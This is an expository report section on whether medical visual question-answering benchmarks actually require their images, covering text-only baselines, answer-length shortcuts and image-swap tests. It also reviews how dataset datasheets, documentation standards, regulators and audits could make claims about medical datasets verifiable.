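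| Dataset | Kinds of image | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | X-ray, CT | 300 |
| SLAKE | X-ray, CT, MRI | 600 |
| MMMU-Med | Various | 1,900 |
| 3D-RAD | CT | 16,000 |
| M3D-VQA | CT | 96,000 |
| ReXVQA | X-ray | 160,000 |
| RadImageNet-VQA | CT, MRI | 750,000 |

Three of the seven datasets contain only one kind of image. Excluding RadImageNet-VQA, those three hold 99% of the images. Butsanets and colleagues made the table to compare their own dataset with its rivals and to show how little CT and MRI the others contain, so it is not a systematic survey.

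Even a dataset with several modalities may have only one for each patient. Every question in RadImageNet-VQA is about a single two-dimensional image, so a model never has to compare a patient's CT with the same patient's MRI. FEDMEKI combines X-rays, ECGs and intensive care measurements but takes them from separate sources, so it apparently can't be used to train a model to read a patient's ECG alongside the same patient's blood tests.

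A narrow dataset can still be good enough for its purpose. A developer building an X-ray reader may need only X-rays, and the datasheet's composition section already covers what a dataset contains. Questions that a model can answer from the text alone are a bigger problem, because makers may not know that their dataset contains them.

### How to test whether questions need their images

Researchers look for questions that can be answered from one kind of data by changing what a model receives and comparing its scores. The simplest test is the text-only baseline, which withholds the image. A high score shows that the text is enough for at least one model. A low score is weaker evidence that the image is needed, because a model with more medical knowledge might still answer correctly without it.

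The baseline also depends on the prompt. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues withheld images from specialist examination questions without telling the models that anything was missing. Earlier research had found that models score much lower when they are told to guess without the image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When asked whether a finding was present, the language models that normally used the X-ray either gave no answer or answered "no", so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct.

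A stricter test is to show the model only the answer options. A model that scores above chance must be relying on clues in the options, such as their length, or on knowing which answers are common. This test cannot detect clues in the question.

Researchers can also keep the question and swap in another patient's image. If the correct answer changes but the model repeats its old answer, the model did not use the image properly for that question. This tests the model more than the dataset, because a question may require the image even if a particular model ignores it.

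### A question that gives away its answer

Butsanets and colleagues give an example from the older datasets in their comparison: "Where does the left renal vein connect to?" This vein, which drains the left kidney, joins the inferior vena cava in nearly everyone. The inferior vena cava is the large vein that returns blood from the lower body to the heart. The answer is in any anatomy textbook, and the model MedGemma-4B responded essentially the same way with and without the scan.

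If a question has the same correct answer for almost every patient's scan, answering it correctly doesn't show that the model used the scan, and swapping in another patient's scan wouldn't help. A question tests image reading only if its correct answer varies between scans. "Is the left renal vein narrowed in this scan?" would work if the dataset had a fair number of scans with each answer. If 95% of the veins were normal, a model could score 95% by always answering "no".

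### Six sets of exam-style questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests on 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, two of them based on image quizzes in medical journals. They averaged the results over 13 configurations of openly available models, counting a model's "thinking" and ordinary modes separately.

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
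|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options (text only) | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would score about 22%. The models scored 40.5 percentage points above that when shown everything and 31.8 points above it without the image, so they kept nearly four-fifths of their advantage over guessing. Adding the images to the options alone raised accuracy by 14 points, but the question text helped much more.

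The exact averages are a little uncertain, because the paper also lists individual results for 13 open models, and these average only 52.4% with everything shown and 46.5% with text only. Counting modes separately may explain the difference. Either way, withholding the image lowers the average score by less than nine points.

Part of the options-only score arises because people who write exam questions often make the correct answer longer and more precise than the wrong ones. In one of the six datasets, MedThinkVQA, the correct answer was the single longest option in 38.5% of questions, while chance would give at most 20%. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on answer options, their lengths and the name of the source dataset. It answered 57.78% of new MedThinkVQA questions correctly without seeing the question or the image.

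They also tested whether ordinary models exploit answer length. In 306 questions, a language model lengthened one or two wrong options while trying to preserve their meaning. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points, and models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often. Some of this could be because the new wording made wrong answers more plausible, but in a control that shortened the correct option instead, models chose that option less often.

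Images can also give away the answer. One question shows an abdominal X-ray with a foreign body, and the correct answer is a filter in the inferior vena cava. The image includes the legible brand name of such a filter. A model that reads the name uses the image, but not as a radiologist would. Such cases are rare, with 65 serious ones found in the whole collection.

### Why filtering can produce a very low text-only score

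Wang and colleagues then selected 1,000 of the 4,432 questions in three of the datasets to make a harder set, also called MedQA-MM. They scored questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, removed or repaired giveaway clues, and excluded cases where a visible medical device revealed the answer. On this set, text-only accuracy was 5.21% and options-only accuracy was 12.33%.

The text-only score is far below the 20% or more that a model would get by guessing. Removing clues should lower a model's score to chance, but not below it. A score this low suggests that the selection favoured questions that models had answered incorrectly without the image.

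Suppose a model guesses at random on 1,000 five-option questions and gets 200 right. If the dataset's makers delete those 200, the model's original answers to the other 800 give a text-only score of 0%. The remaining questions are no different from the deleted ones, and a second model guessing independently would still get about 20% of them right. The 0% score results from the deletion and does not show that the questions require an image.

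Real models learn from similar data and make many of the same mistakes, so a filter based on some models also lowers the scores of others. Some of the remaining questions may have text that points to the wrong answer, for instance when the history suggests a common disease but the scan shows a rare one. These questions do require the image, but the 5.21% doesn't show how many there are.

When shown the image, question and options, models scored 26.59% on the filtered set, which is not far above chance and slightly lower than the 28.47% they scored without the question. The filter therefore left largely questions that these models cannot answer even with the image. Some of the questions may be faulty. Three medical experts examined 70 wrong answers and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or data.

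Wang and colleagues fairly describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts. A better measure of the filter would be the text-only score of models that were not used in the selection, reported next to the chance level.

### Chest X-rays with the wrong patient

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions based on MIMIC-CXR and related datasets. Gemma-4-26B scored 68.8%, the highest of the language models that received the X-rays. MedGemma-27B-text received only the questions and scored 55.3%, outscoring two of the models that received the X-rays. However, its score was only 3.3 percentage points above the 52.0% that answering "no" to every question would have scored.

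The pooled score hides large differences between groups of questions. In one group of 452, the finding is always present, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The text-only model scored 91.8% on this group because it usually answers "yes", and it beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points.

To compare the systems fairly, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for "yes" and "no" questions, on the 1,976 questions whose correct answer depends on the X-ray. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%, and the gap was 10.4 points on the questions that both answered. The text-only model's small lead over chance came entirely from questions about whether a sentence from a report fits the X-ray. Some of those sentences contained a deliberate error, and the model could apparently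 sometimes recognise the error from the wording. A simple image classifier with no language model scored 66.0% on the 1,400 questions in this group that it could answer.

Lotfinia and colleagues then swapped the X-rays. In one version, the new patient's X-ray had the same correct answer as the original, and in the other it had the opposite one. The table shows how many originally correct answers changed:

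| System | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when it was reversed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(The difference for Gemma-4-26B is not an exact subtraction because it leaves out questions that the model did not answer under both swaps.)

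The difference between the two percentages matters more than either one alone, because a model that changes its answers at random would also change many when the correct answer was reversed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both versions, so there is little sign that it followed the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" every time, even though it received every X-ray. The first four systems used the images, but they left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the X-ray showed the opposite. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 CheXpert questions.

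Lotfinia and colleagues matched the swapped-in X-rays only on the finding in question, so a model might have responded to a tube or another disease that often accompanies that finding. An earlier audit found wrong labels in MIMIC-CXR, which would make a model look less responsive than it is.

Plain accuracy can be misleading, as a comparison with radiologists shows. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another 80 cases, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "yes", as it usually did.

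### RadImageNet-VQA compared with older datasets

Butsanets and colleagues designed RadImageNet-VQA to avoid questions like the one about the renal vein. They generated the questions from templates and took the wrong options for each disease question from the same part of the body as the right answer, so a model cannot rule out a knee injury just because the question mentions the lungs.

Without the images, several models scored between 11.5% and 33% on open-ended questions from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, but only 2% to 10% on those from RadImageNet-VQA. On RadImageNet-VQA's multiple-choice questions, they scored about 25%, which is what random guessing would score with four options.

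Better questions probably explain part of this improvement, but the new dataset is also harder. It covers 97 kinds of disease or injury, so a guess on an open-ended question is rarely right. Even with the images, the 12 models that Butsanets and colleagues tested scored between 9.8% and 30.6% on its open-ended disease questions. Comparing text-only scores across datasets can therefore be misleading unless the scores with images are also reported.

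Butsanets and colleagues call the dataset "free from linguistic shortcuts", which is too strong. In an appendix, they report that one model, Lingshu-7B, often answers with a common disease of the body part named in the question, such as pneumonia for the lung, and that this leaves a narrow range of shortcuts.

The text-only comparison also covers only the open-ended and multiple-choice questions, not the yes/no ones. The dataset's test set has 1,000 images, 719 of them abnormal, and 1,000 questions on whether a scan is abnormal, apparently one per image. If so, a program that always answered "yes" would score about 72% on these questions. Only one of the 12 models scored higher when given the images, at 74.4%.

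### Is clinical text a legitimate source of answers?

Doctors use text, such as a patient's age, symptoms and blood results, as well as images. A model that ignored this evidence would be a poor assistant. On this view, a high text-only score may simply mean that a dataset resembles medical practice.

Pokrywka and colleagues provide some support for this. They sorted 286 image questions from Polish specialist examinations by how much each depends on its image:

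| What a candidate needs | Questions |
|---|---|
| Text only | 15 (5.2%) |
| Both text and image | 131 (45.8%) |
| Mainly the image | 140 (49.0%) |

In about half of these questions, the text contributes real clinical evidence. A text-only score above chance is not a flaw when a question gives the patient's symptoms and expects the candidate to combine them with an ECG.

The objection holds for a dataset presented as a test of general medical reasoning, but not for one presented as a test of image reading. Suppose models score 63% on a dataset with the images and 54% without them, and a new model then scores 66% with them. The new model may be better at reading scans, or it may know more medicine and have gained all three points from the text. A hospital that wants help reading scans cannot tell which from the score.

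Text can also contain the answer that the image is supposed to provide. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, gave six open models a chest X-ray with its radiology report, or a scan of the retina with clinical notes. They then replaced either the image or the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Changing the text had a far greater effect than changing the image. For two of the models, replacing the report made over 60% of correct answers on chest X-rays wrong.

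Following the report is sometimes reasonable, since the radiologist who wrote it had seen the original X-ray. But a careful doctor would notice that the report and the image disagree, while these models had to answer yes or no and were often confident when wrong. A high score on X-rays with reports also doesn't show that a model could find the disease before a report is written, which is when a hospital would most want its help.

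Dataset makers could answer much of the objection by scoring questions that depend mainly on the image separately from the rest. They could then keep the clinical text and still show how well a model reads images. In the Polish study, the best model scored 79.0% overall, but the models did worse on the image-dependent questions.

### What a datasheet could report

The standard datasheet has no question about text-only baselines. Its question on errors, noise and redundancies comes closest, but a dataset question about where the renal vein connects, which can be answered without the image, is none of these. Dataset makers could mention the problem in the *uses* section, but nothing prompts them to test for it, so they could complete the form truthfully without discovering that a model can answer most of their questions from the text alone.

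A useful entry for a hypothetical dataset of 5,000 questions about CT scans might read: "Three models averaged 61% with everything shown, 48% without the scan and 31% with only the answer options. Random guessing would average 25%. Two radiologists judged that 3,100 questions require the scan, and on those the models averaged 58% with it and 29% without it." A reader could then see that the 3,100 questions test image reading much better than the full set does.

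The entry should also name the models, the date and the wording of the prompt. Text-only scores rise with a model's medical knowledge. In tests by Wang and colleagues, they ranged from about 35% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model to 62% for GPT-5.4, so a baseline from a weak model could understate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. Makers who filtered their questions should give the text-only score before and after, and state whether they used the same models to filter and to test.

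A swap test tests a particular model, so dataset makers cannot run it once for all users. They can make it easy to run by including a second image for each question that reverses the correct answer.

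## Who checks a datasheet, and how could its answers be made verifiable?

Independent researchers found most of the problems described so far, after the datasets were public. Conference reviewers, journal editors, hosting platforms, funders and medical device regulators could look earlier. Most of them check that a document exists or that its fields are filled in, and few are required to compare it with the data.

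### Conferences, journals, platforms and funders

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a separate track for datasets since 2021. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes how its rules have grown. Authors must supply a public link to the data and a licence, and since 2023 they have had to disclose any use of language models. For 2025 the organisers added a formal checklist and required metadata in the Croissant format. They have encouraged authors to complete a datasheet or a similar form, but have not required it.

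A program can confirm that a Croissant file has the right format and that a link works. Reviewers can also download the data, but Winata and colleagues write that they often lack the time, tools or guidance to interpret even the metadata. FEDMEKI, whose datasheet contradicts other pages of the same paper, appeared in this track in 2024. Among other conferences, ICML and ICLR required neither a checklist nor a datasheet for dataset papers as of 2025, and the main computer vision conferences did not promote them either.

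Medical journals rely on reporting guidelines, such as TRIPOD+AI for prediction models and CLAIM for imaging studies. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that these guidelines set out what researchers should report but not in what form. Two studies can therefore both report how they divided their data in ways that nobody can compare. An editor can use the checklist to confirm that a study describes how it divided its data, but needs the study's files to check that the description is true.

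Platforms mostly reward completed documentation fields, as Kaggle does with its usability score. In 2025, the Radiological Society of North America launched a searchable catalogue of dataset and model cards, which makes documentation easier to find. But *VIDS* notes that even a thorough card can accompany a completely unstructured archive.

Funders act earliest. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing them. Because applicants write the plan before the data exist, it can commit them to searching for duplicates but cannot include the results. A funder could withhold the last payment until it receives those results.

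### Device regulators and the EU AI Act

Regulators have more power, though mainly over companies. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must track where the data came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it, and examine it for biases and gaps. The data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. A developer could not show that the data meets this standard by citing an unexplained "no" in someone else's datasheet.

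The Act also lets notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices in the EU, obtain full access to the training, validation and test data where they need it for their assessment. Conference reviewers and journal editors have no comparable right.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their start date at August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The duties will fall on the company that sells the device, not on a research team whose public dataset the company used. The team may still be affected, because a company that is responsible for its data has a reason to prefer datasets that come with evidence.

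Kirchhoff and colleagues note that the EU's existing Medical Device Regulation emphasizes documenting the data developers use for verification and validation. In October 2021, the American, Canadian and British device regulators jointly published ten guiding principles, one of which is that developers should keep training and test data independent and consider patients, equipment and sites as possible sources of overlap. Checking for these would have caught the brain MRI slices that came from the same patients. But the principles don't require developers to let outsiders check.

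### Grading what the documents contain

Winata and colleagues propose DataRubrics to give reviewers something firmer than a checklist of "yes", "no" and "N/A". It has ten criteria: the source of the data, who annotated it, how new it is, how it was created, what it is useful for, the annotation guidelines, quality assurance, human languages, other formal languages (such as notations for molecules), and whether the code is public. A grader picks from defined labels, gives a reason for each choice and cites the passage that supports it.

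Experts used the criteria to grade 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track between 2022 and 2024, some accepted and some rejected. One expert graded each paper and a second looked for mistakes. Separately, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini graded up to 100 dataset papers a year from each of several conferences.

At several of these conferences, the share of papers with annotation guidelines and quality assurance rose over the period. At NeurIPS, accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to have guidelines. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the track's policy works even on rejected papers. It could equally mean that reviewers gave the guidelines little weight.

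The most useful result is that 26% of the human graders' annotations were still wrong after the second expert's review, in a sample of 100 that the team rechecked with the model's output at hand. Many of the mistakes were about whether people or a model had annotated a dataset, and the grading model made similar ones. Because the recheck started from the model's answers, it may have missed errors that the graders and the model shared. That model, GPT-4.1-mini, is far behind those of late 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how well a current model would grade.

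Winata and colleagues instruct the model to judge strictly by the content of the paper, so even a better grader would give credit for false statements. False statements also earn credit in the surveys of completeness.

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about this limit. It turns 143 ethical and practical concerns into questions about documents, such as whether a document mentions that people consented. The possible answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification". If the dataset's makers write that consent was voluntary, the answer is "yes". If they also include the message that participants received, the answer becomes "yes with evidence", and an auditor can read the message and judge whether people were free to refuse.

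A "no" in TEDI means only that the documentation lacks the information, so it isn't a finding about the data. Hutiri and colleagues applied the questions to 114 datasets that contain human voices and found that few had documentation on consent, privacy or harmful content. Documentation was more likely to cover such matters when the recordings had been collected directly or through crowdsourcing than when they had been scraped from the internet. None of this is specific to medicine, but the four answers would work just as well for hospital data. FEDMEKI's statement that its sources "are already de-identified" would get a "yes", and adding a method and a failure rate would earn it the higher mark.

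### Forms that a program can check

Other proposals move some of the checking to software. *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* (Zargari Marandi, Frahm and Milojevic, 2025) extends the datasheet for tables of patient data, adding a data dictionary, which defines every column, and a checklist of 24 items. An accompanying program can test the first 15, for instance that no two rows are the same, missing values all have the same code and numbers fall within the range in the dictionary. People have to tick the other nine by hand.

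The program finds repeated rows, but it misses a patient who was entered twice under different numbers, because the two rows differ. A range check finds a body mass index of 2,000 but not one of 35 that should have been 25. A range check can also do harm if the range is too narrow. The sample dictionary gives 4 to 11 for the white blood cell count, which is roughly the range in healthy people, and patients with serious infections often exceed it. If a maker copied that range and deleted everything outside it, the dataset would pass the test but lose some of the sickest patients.

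The last manual item is that the dataset contains "no sensitive data including name, address, or identity number". This again confuses sensitive data with identifying data, since a table of diagnoses without names would pass.

For images, the standard in *VIDS* stores a small provenance file next to each annotation. The file can hold the annotator's code and qualifications, the software, the date, the minutes spent and the name of a reviewer. A program then checks the whole dataset against 21 rules, or 15 for a quick prototype, which takes seconds for a typical dataset of about a hundred patients. The provenance rule is deliberately easy to pass, requiring only an annotator's code and the name of a tool. *VIDS* acknowledges that the standard enforces documentation of quality and not quality itself, but argues that a bad dataset in this format is at least visibly bad, which is a fair defence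 as long as somebody inspects the dataset.

Kirchhoff and colleagues designed MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance) for dataset collections. For each source, the makers of a collection record its name and identifier, how much of it they reused, and whether their version is a subset, a new version or a derivative. They also record how they searched for duplicates (by patient, study, series or single image) and whether the collection overlaps with others. If every dataset in a planned collection had one of these machine-readable files, a program could flag shared sources before anyone combined the data. Such a check would have exposed the two routes from LiTS to AbdomenAtlas.

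MAP also permits "unknown" as an answer, a clear improvement on the datasheet. But its field for duplicates covers whether the makers "checked and removed" them, so a "no" could mean that they never searched or that they searched and kept what they found. The makers describe their method in a text box, with no separate field for a threshold or a miss rate.

| What the makers provide | What passes anyway |
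|---|---|
| DAIMS: no two rows are the same | One patient under two numbers |
| VIDS: a file lists the training and test parts | The same patient in both parts |
| VIDS: each annotation has an annotator and a tool | A wrong diagnosis |
| MAP: sources and search method | A search that misses most copies |

These designs are still worth having because they let a platform detect a missing answer automatically. Refusing an upload that lacks a provenance file would take the platform almost no effort. But somebody has to run a further test on the data or consult the source records to find what is in the right-hand column.

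### Labelling each statement by its evidence

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to record the results of such tests. The audit traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard benchmark for models that classify time series. Some contain medical recordings. Researchers had measured pigs' airway pressure to learn whether it reveals bleeding, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each trace. Similarly, ECGs from a competition on locating heart attack damage are used to test whether a model can identify which of four people each belongs to.

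Every value in the audit has a label for the kind of evidence behind it:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Source text | A passage in the original publication or documentation, with its location |
| Shipped data | Something the auditors computed from the files |
| Inference | A conclusion the auditors drew from the first two |
| Intended deployment | A judgment about how people would use the model, such as whether it would meet new patients |

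If the sources did not settle a point, the auditors had to write "unknown" or "undocumented" and note what was missing. They treated a fluent but unsupported account as a defect.

The leakage results show the effect of this rule most clearly. In 41 of the 128 datasets, the training and test parts share identical series or a source they should not share, such as the same people. Another 65 lack the information needed to decide. Seven have properly separated parts, and the remaining 15 are simulated or come from different periods of one continuing process. If the only possible answers had been "problem found" and "no problem found", the audit would have put 87 datasets in the second group, although the auditors could confirm separation for only seven.

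Dataset makers could label their own answers in the same way. They would label "The sources are de-identified" as "source text", meaning that they repeated a claim without testing it. They would label "No two files are identical" as "shipped data", and anyone with the files could repeat the comparison.

Swelam and colleagues also show that such an audit no longer needs a large number of human readers. AI agents drafted each record from the original publications, with quotations for the decisive claims. A second agent reread the references and marked each claim as confirmed, misquoted, contradicted or not found. Two more agents rederived the verdicts, and another reconciled them. Swelam and colleagues decided the cases where the agents disagreed or had low confidence. The method's weakness is that a mistake all the agents made with confidence could escape human review.

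### Rewriting one "no"

Suppose the makers of a dataset of 2,000 CT scans searched for copies and found none. On a standard datasheet, they could just write "No." The entry below gives the same finding in a form others can test. Its method, threshold and miss rates come from Kirchhoff and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | "We shrank each scan to 16 × 16 × 16 points, calculated a perceptual hash, and compared all 1,999,000 pairs. We also compared our hashes with the public list of about 526,000." |
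| Threshold | "We counted a pair as copies if at most 100 of 4,096 bits differed." |
| Result | "No pairs met the threshold." |
| Miss rate | "In a published test, this search missed 4% of copies with extreme brightness values cut off and 91% of copies cropped by two voxels on each side." |
| Not tested | "Rotated or mirrored copies, and different scans of the same patient." |
| Date and version | "October 12, 2026, version 1.2. The program and the hashes are in the download." |

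The miss rate changes what the result means. Let *s* be the share of copies of a certain kind that the search catches. If *m* such copies are in the dataset and the search treats each independently, the probability that it finds none of them is

(1 − *s*)ᵐ

For copies with altered brightness, *s* is 0.962. The search would miss even a single copy only about 4% of the time, so the clean result is good evidence that there are none. For cropped copies, *s* is 0.087. If the dataset contained 32 of them, the search would still find none about 5% of the time (0.913³² ≈ 0.054). A reader who sees only the answer "no" can't tell that the search nearly rules out copies with altered brightness but could have missed 32 cropped ones.

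Better still, the makers could crop a few hundred of their own scans and measure the miss rate themselves, since their images may differ from those in the published test. For clinical notes, Imanov and colleagues suggest reporting the share of near-duplicates at a range of thresholds, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most flattering figure.

### What documentation costs

Good documentation can take a lot of work. The Healthsheet for AI-READI, a diabetes dataset from the Bridge2AI programme, took more than 15 people over two months. They presumably had other work too, so the total was less than 30 months of full-time labour, but few university groups could spare even a fraction of that. The benefit goes mostly to other people. If 200 teams would each need 20 hours to trace a dataset's sources, one good record saves them 4,000 hours.

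Some answers also take much more work to verify than others. A computer can compare hashes. Having a radiologist reread the 300 random X-rays needed to put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate takes about ten hours, at two minutes each. Checking diagnoses against biopsies may take months of negotiation before the check can begin. A journal or funder that required all these checks for every dataset would probably get fewer datasets, and small hospitals, whose patients are already scarce in public data, would be the first to drop out.

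A sensible rule would therefore require more checking the more a dataset is used. Every maker can write "not checked", which takes less effort than inventing an answer. Automatic searches could be compulsory for any public release. The expensive work makes sense for datasets that many developers use or that a company relies on for a medical device, and those users could share the cost.

This depends on reviewers not punishing candour. If a paper with three "not checked" entries is rated lower than one with three unsupported "no" answers, authors will learn to write "no" when they haven't checked.

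### Does reported metadata predict how a model will perform?

Such costs are easier to justify if documentation helps developers predict how a model will perform at a new hospital. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a preprint, covers 100 studies that tested a medical imaging model on both internal and outside data. The typical drop in AUC from internal to outside data was 0.09, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The preprint then tries to predict each study's drop from 13 facts about the study, including training set size, model type, number of hospitals and whether patients' demographics were reported.

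It measures success by cross-validated R², which compares the predictions for studies held out of training with a much simpler guess, the average loss:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. It was −0.34 with three metadata facts and −0.61 with all 13, so using all 13 gave a squared error 61% larger than guessing the average. The preprint concludes that the literature has a structural reporting gap.

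The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The search found exactly 100 records and all met the criteria, which would be extraordinary for a systematic search of a field this size. The results table marks six of the 13 facts "Not extracted", although the final model supposedly used all 13. A flexible model with 100 examples and many weak predictors can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so a negative R² does not show that the facts contain no information. Fitting chance patterns would also explain why adding facts made the model worse.

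Even a flawless version would reveal little about datasheets, because the 13 facts mostly describe the study and its model. Several are crude, such as whether the study mentioned demographics at all, and none is a measured label error rate, duplicate count or patient overlap. A proper test would check whether those figures predict the loss across a group of datasets, but too few makers report them. For now, the case for verifiable answers rests on individual audits such as those of Fitzpatrick17k and the brain MRI collections.

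### Claims that need hospital records

Some answers stay out of reach of any program that has only the published files:

| Claim | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The makers copied a measurement correctly | The original chart |
| A diagnosis agrees with the final one | Biopsy results or later notes |
| Two patient codes never belong to the same person | The key that links codes to names |
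| The makers included every eligible patient | The hospital's own list of patients |
| Patients consented, or a committee waived consent | Consent forms or the committee's decision |
| An attempt at re-identification named the right person | The key that links codes to names |

Imanov and colleagues propose a partial solution to this for clinical text. A hospital that cannot release its notes can still publish a log of each processing step, summary statistics, and a checksum for every version of the data. An outsider can then see which de-identification program ran, what share of notes people reviewed by hand, and whether the makers split the data by patient. Their demonstration on 498,000 synthetic notes shows that the record-keeping is feasible, but not that a real hospital would agree to publish such records. A log can show that a program ran, but not that it removed every name, and a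 matching checksum proves only that the file has not changed.

A confidential audit could verify more. The makers would first publish a checksum of the finished dataset. An auditor bound to secrecy would then draw a random sample, which the makers could not correct in advance, and compare it with the charts inside the hospital. The auditor would release only the counts. If the auditor checked 600 of 40,000 records and found six wrong diagnoses, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.4% to 2%. With the key linking codes to patients, the auditor could also count patients who appear twice and confirm whether a re-identification test had succeeded.

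Such an audit lets another person see identifiable records, which is a small loss of privacy, and an auditor whom the makers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient. Charts also contain mistakes, so agreement with the chart does not prove that a patient had the disease. Because the checksum ties the result to one version of the dataset, makers who later correct labels or add patients need at least a new check of the records they changed.
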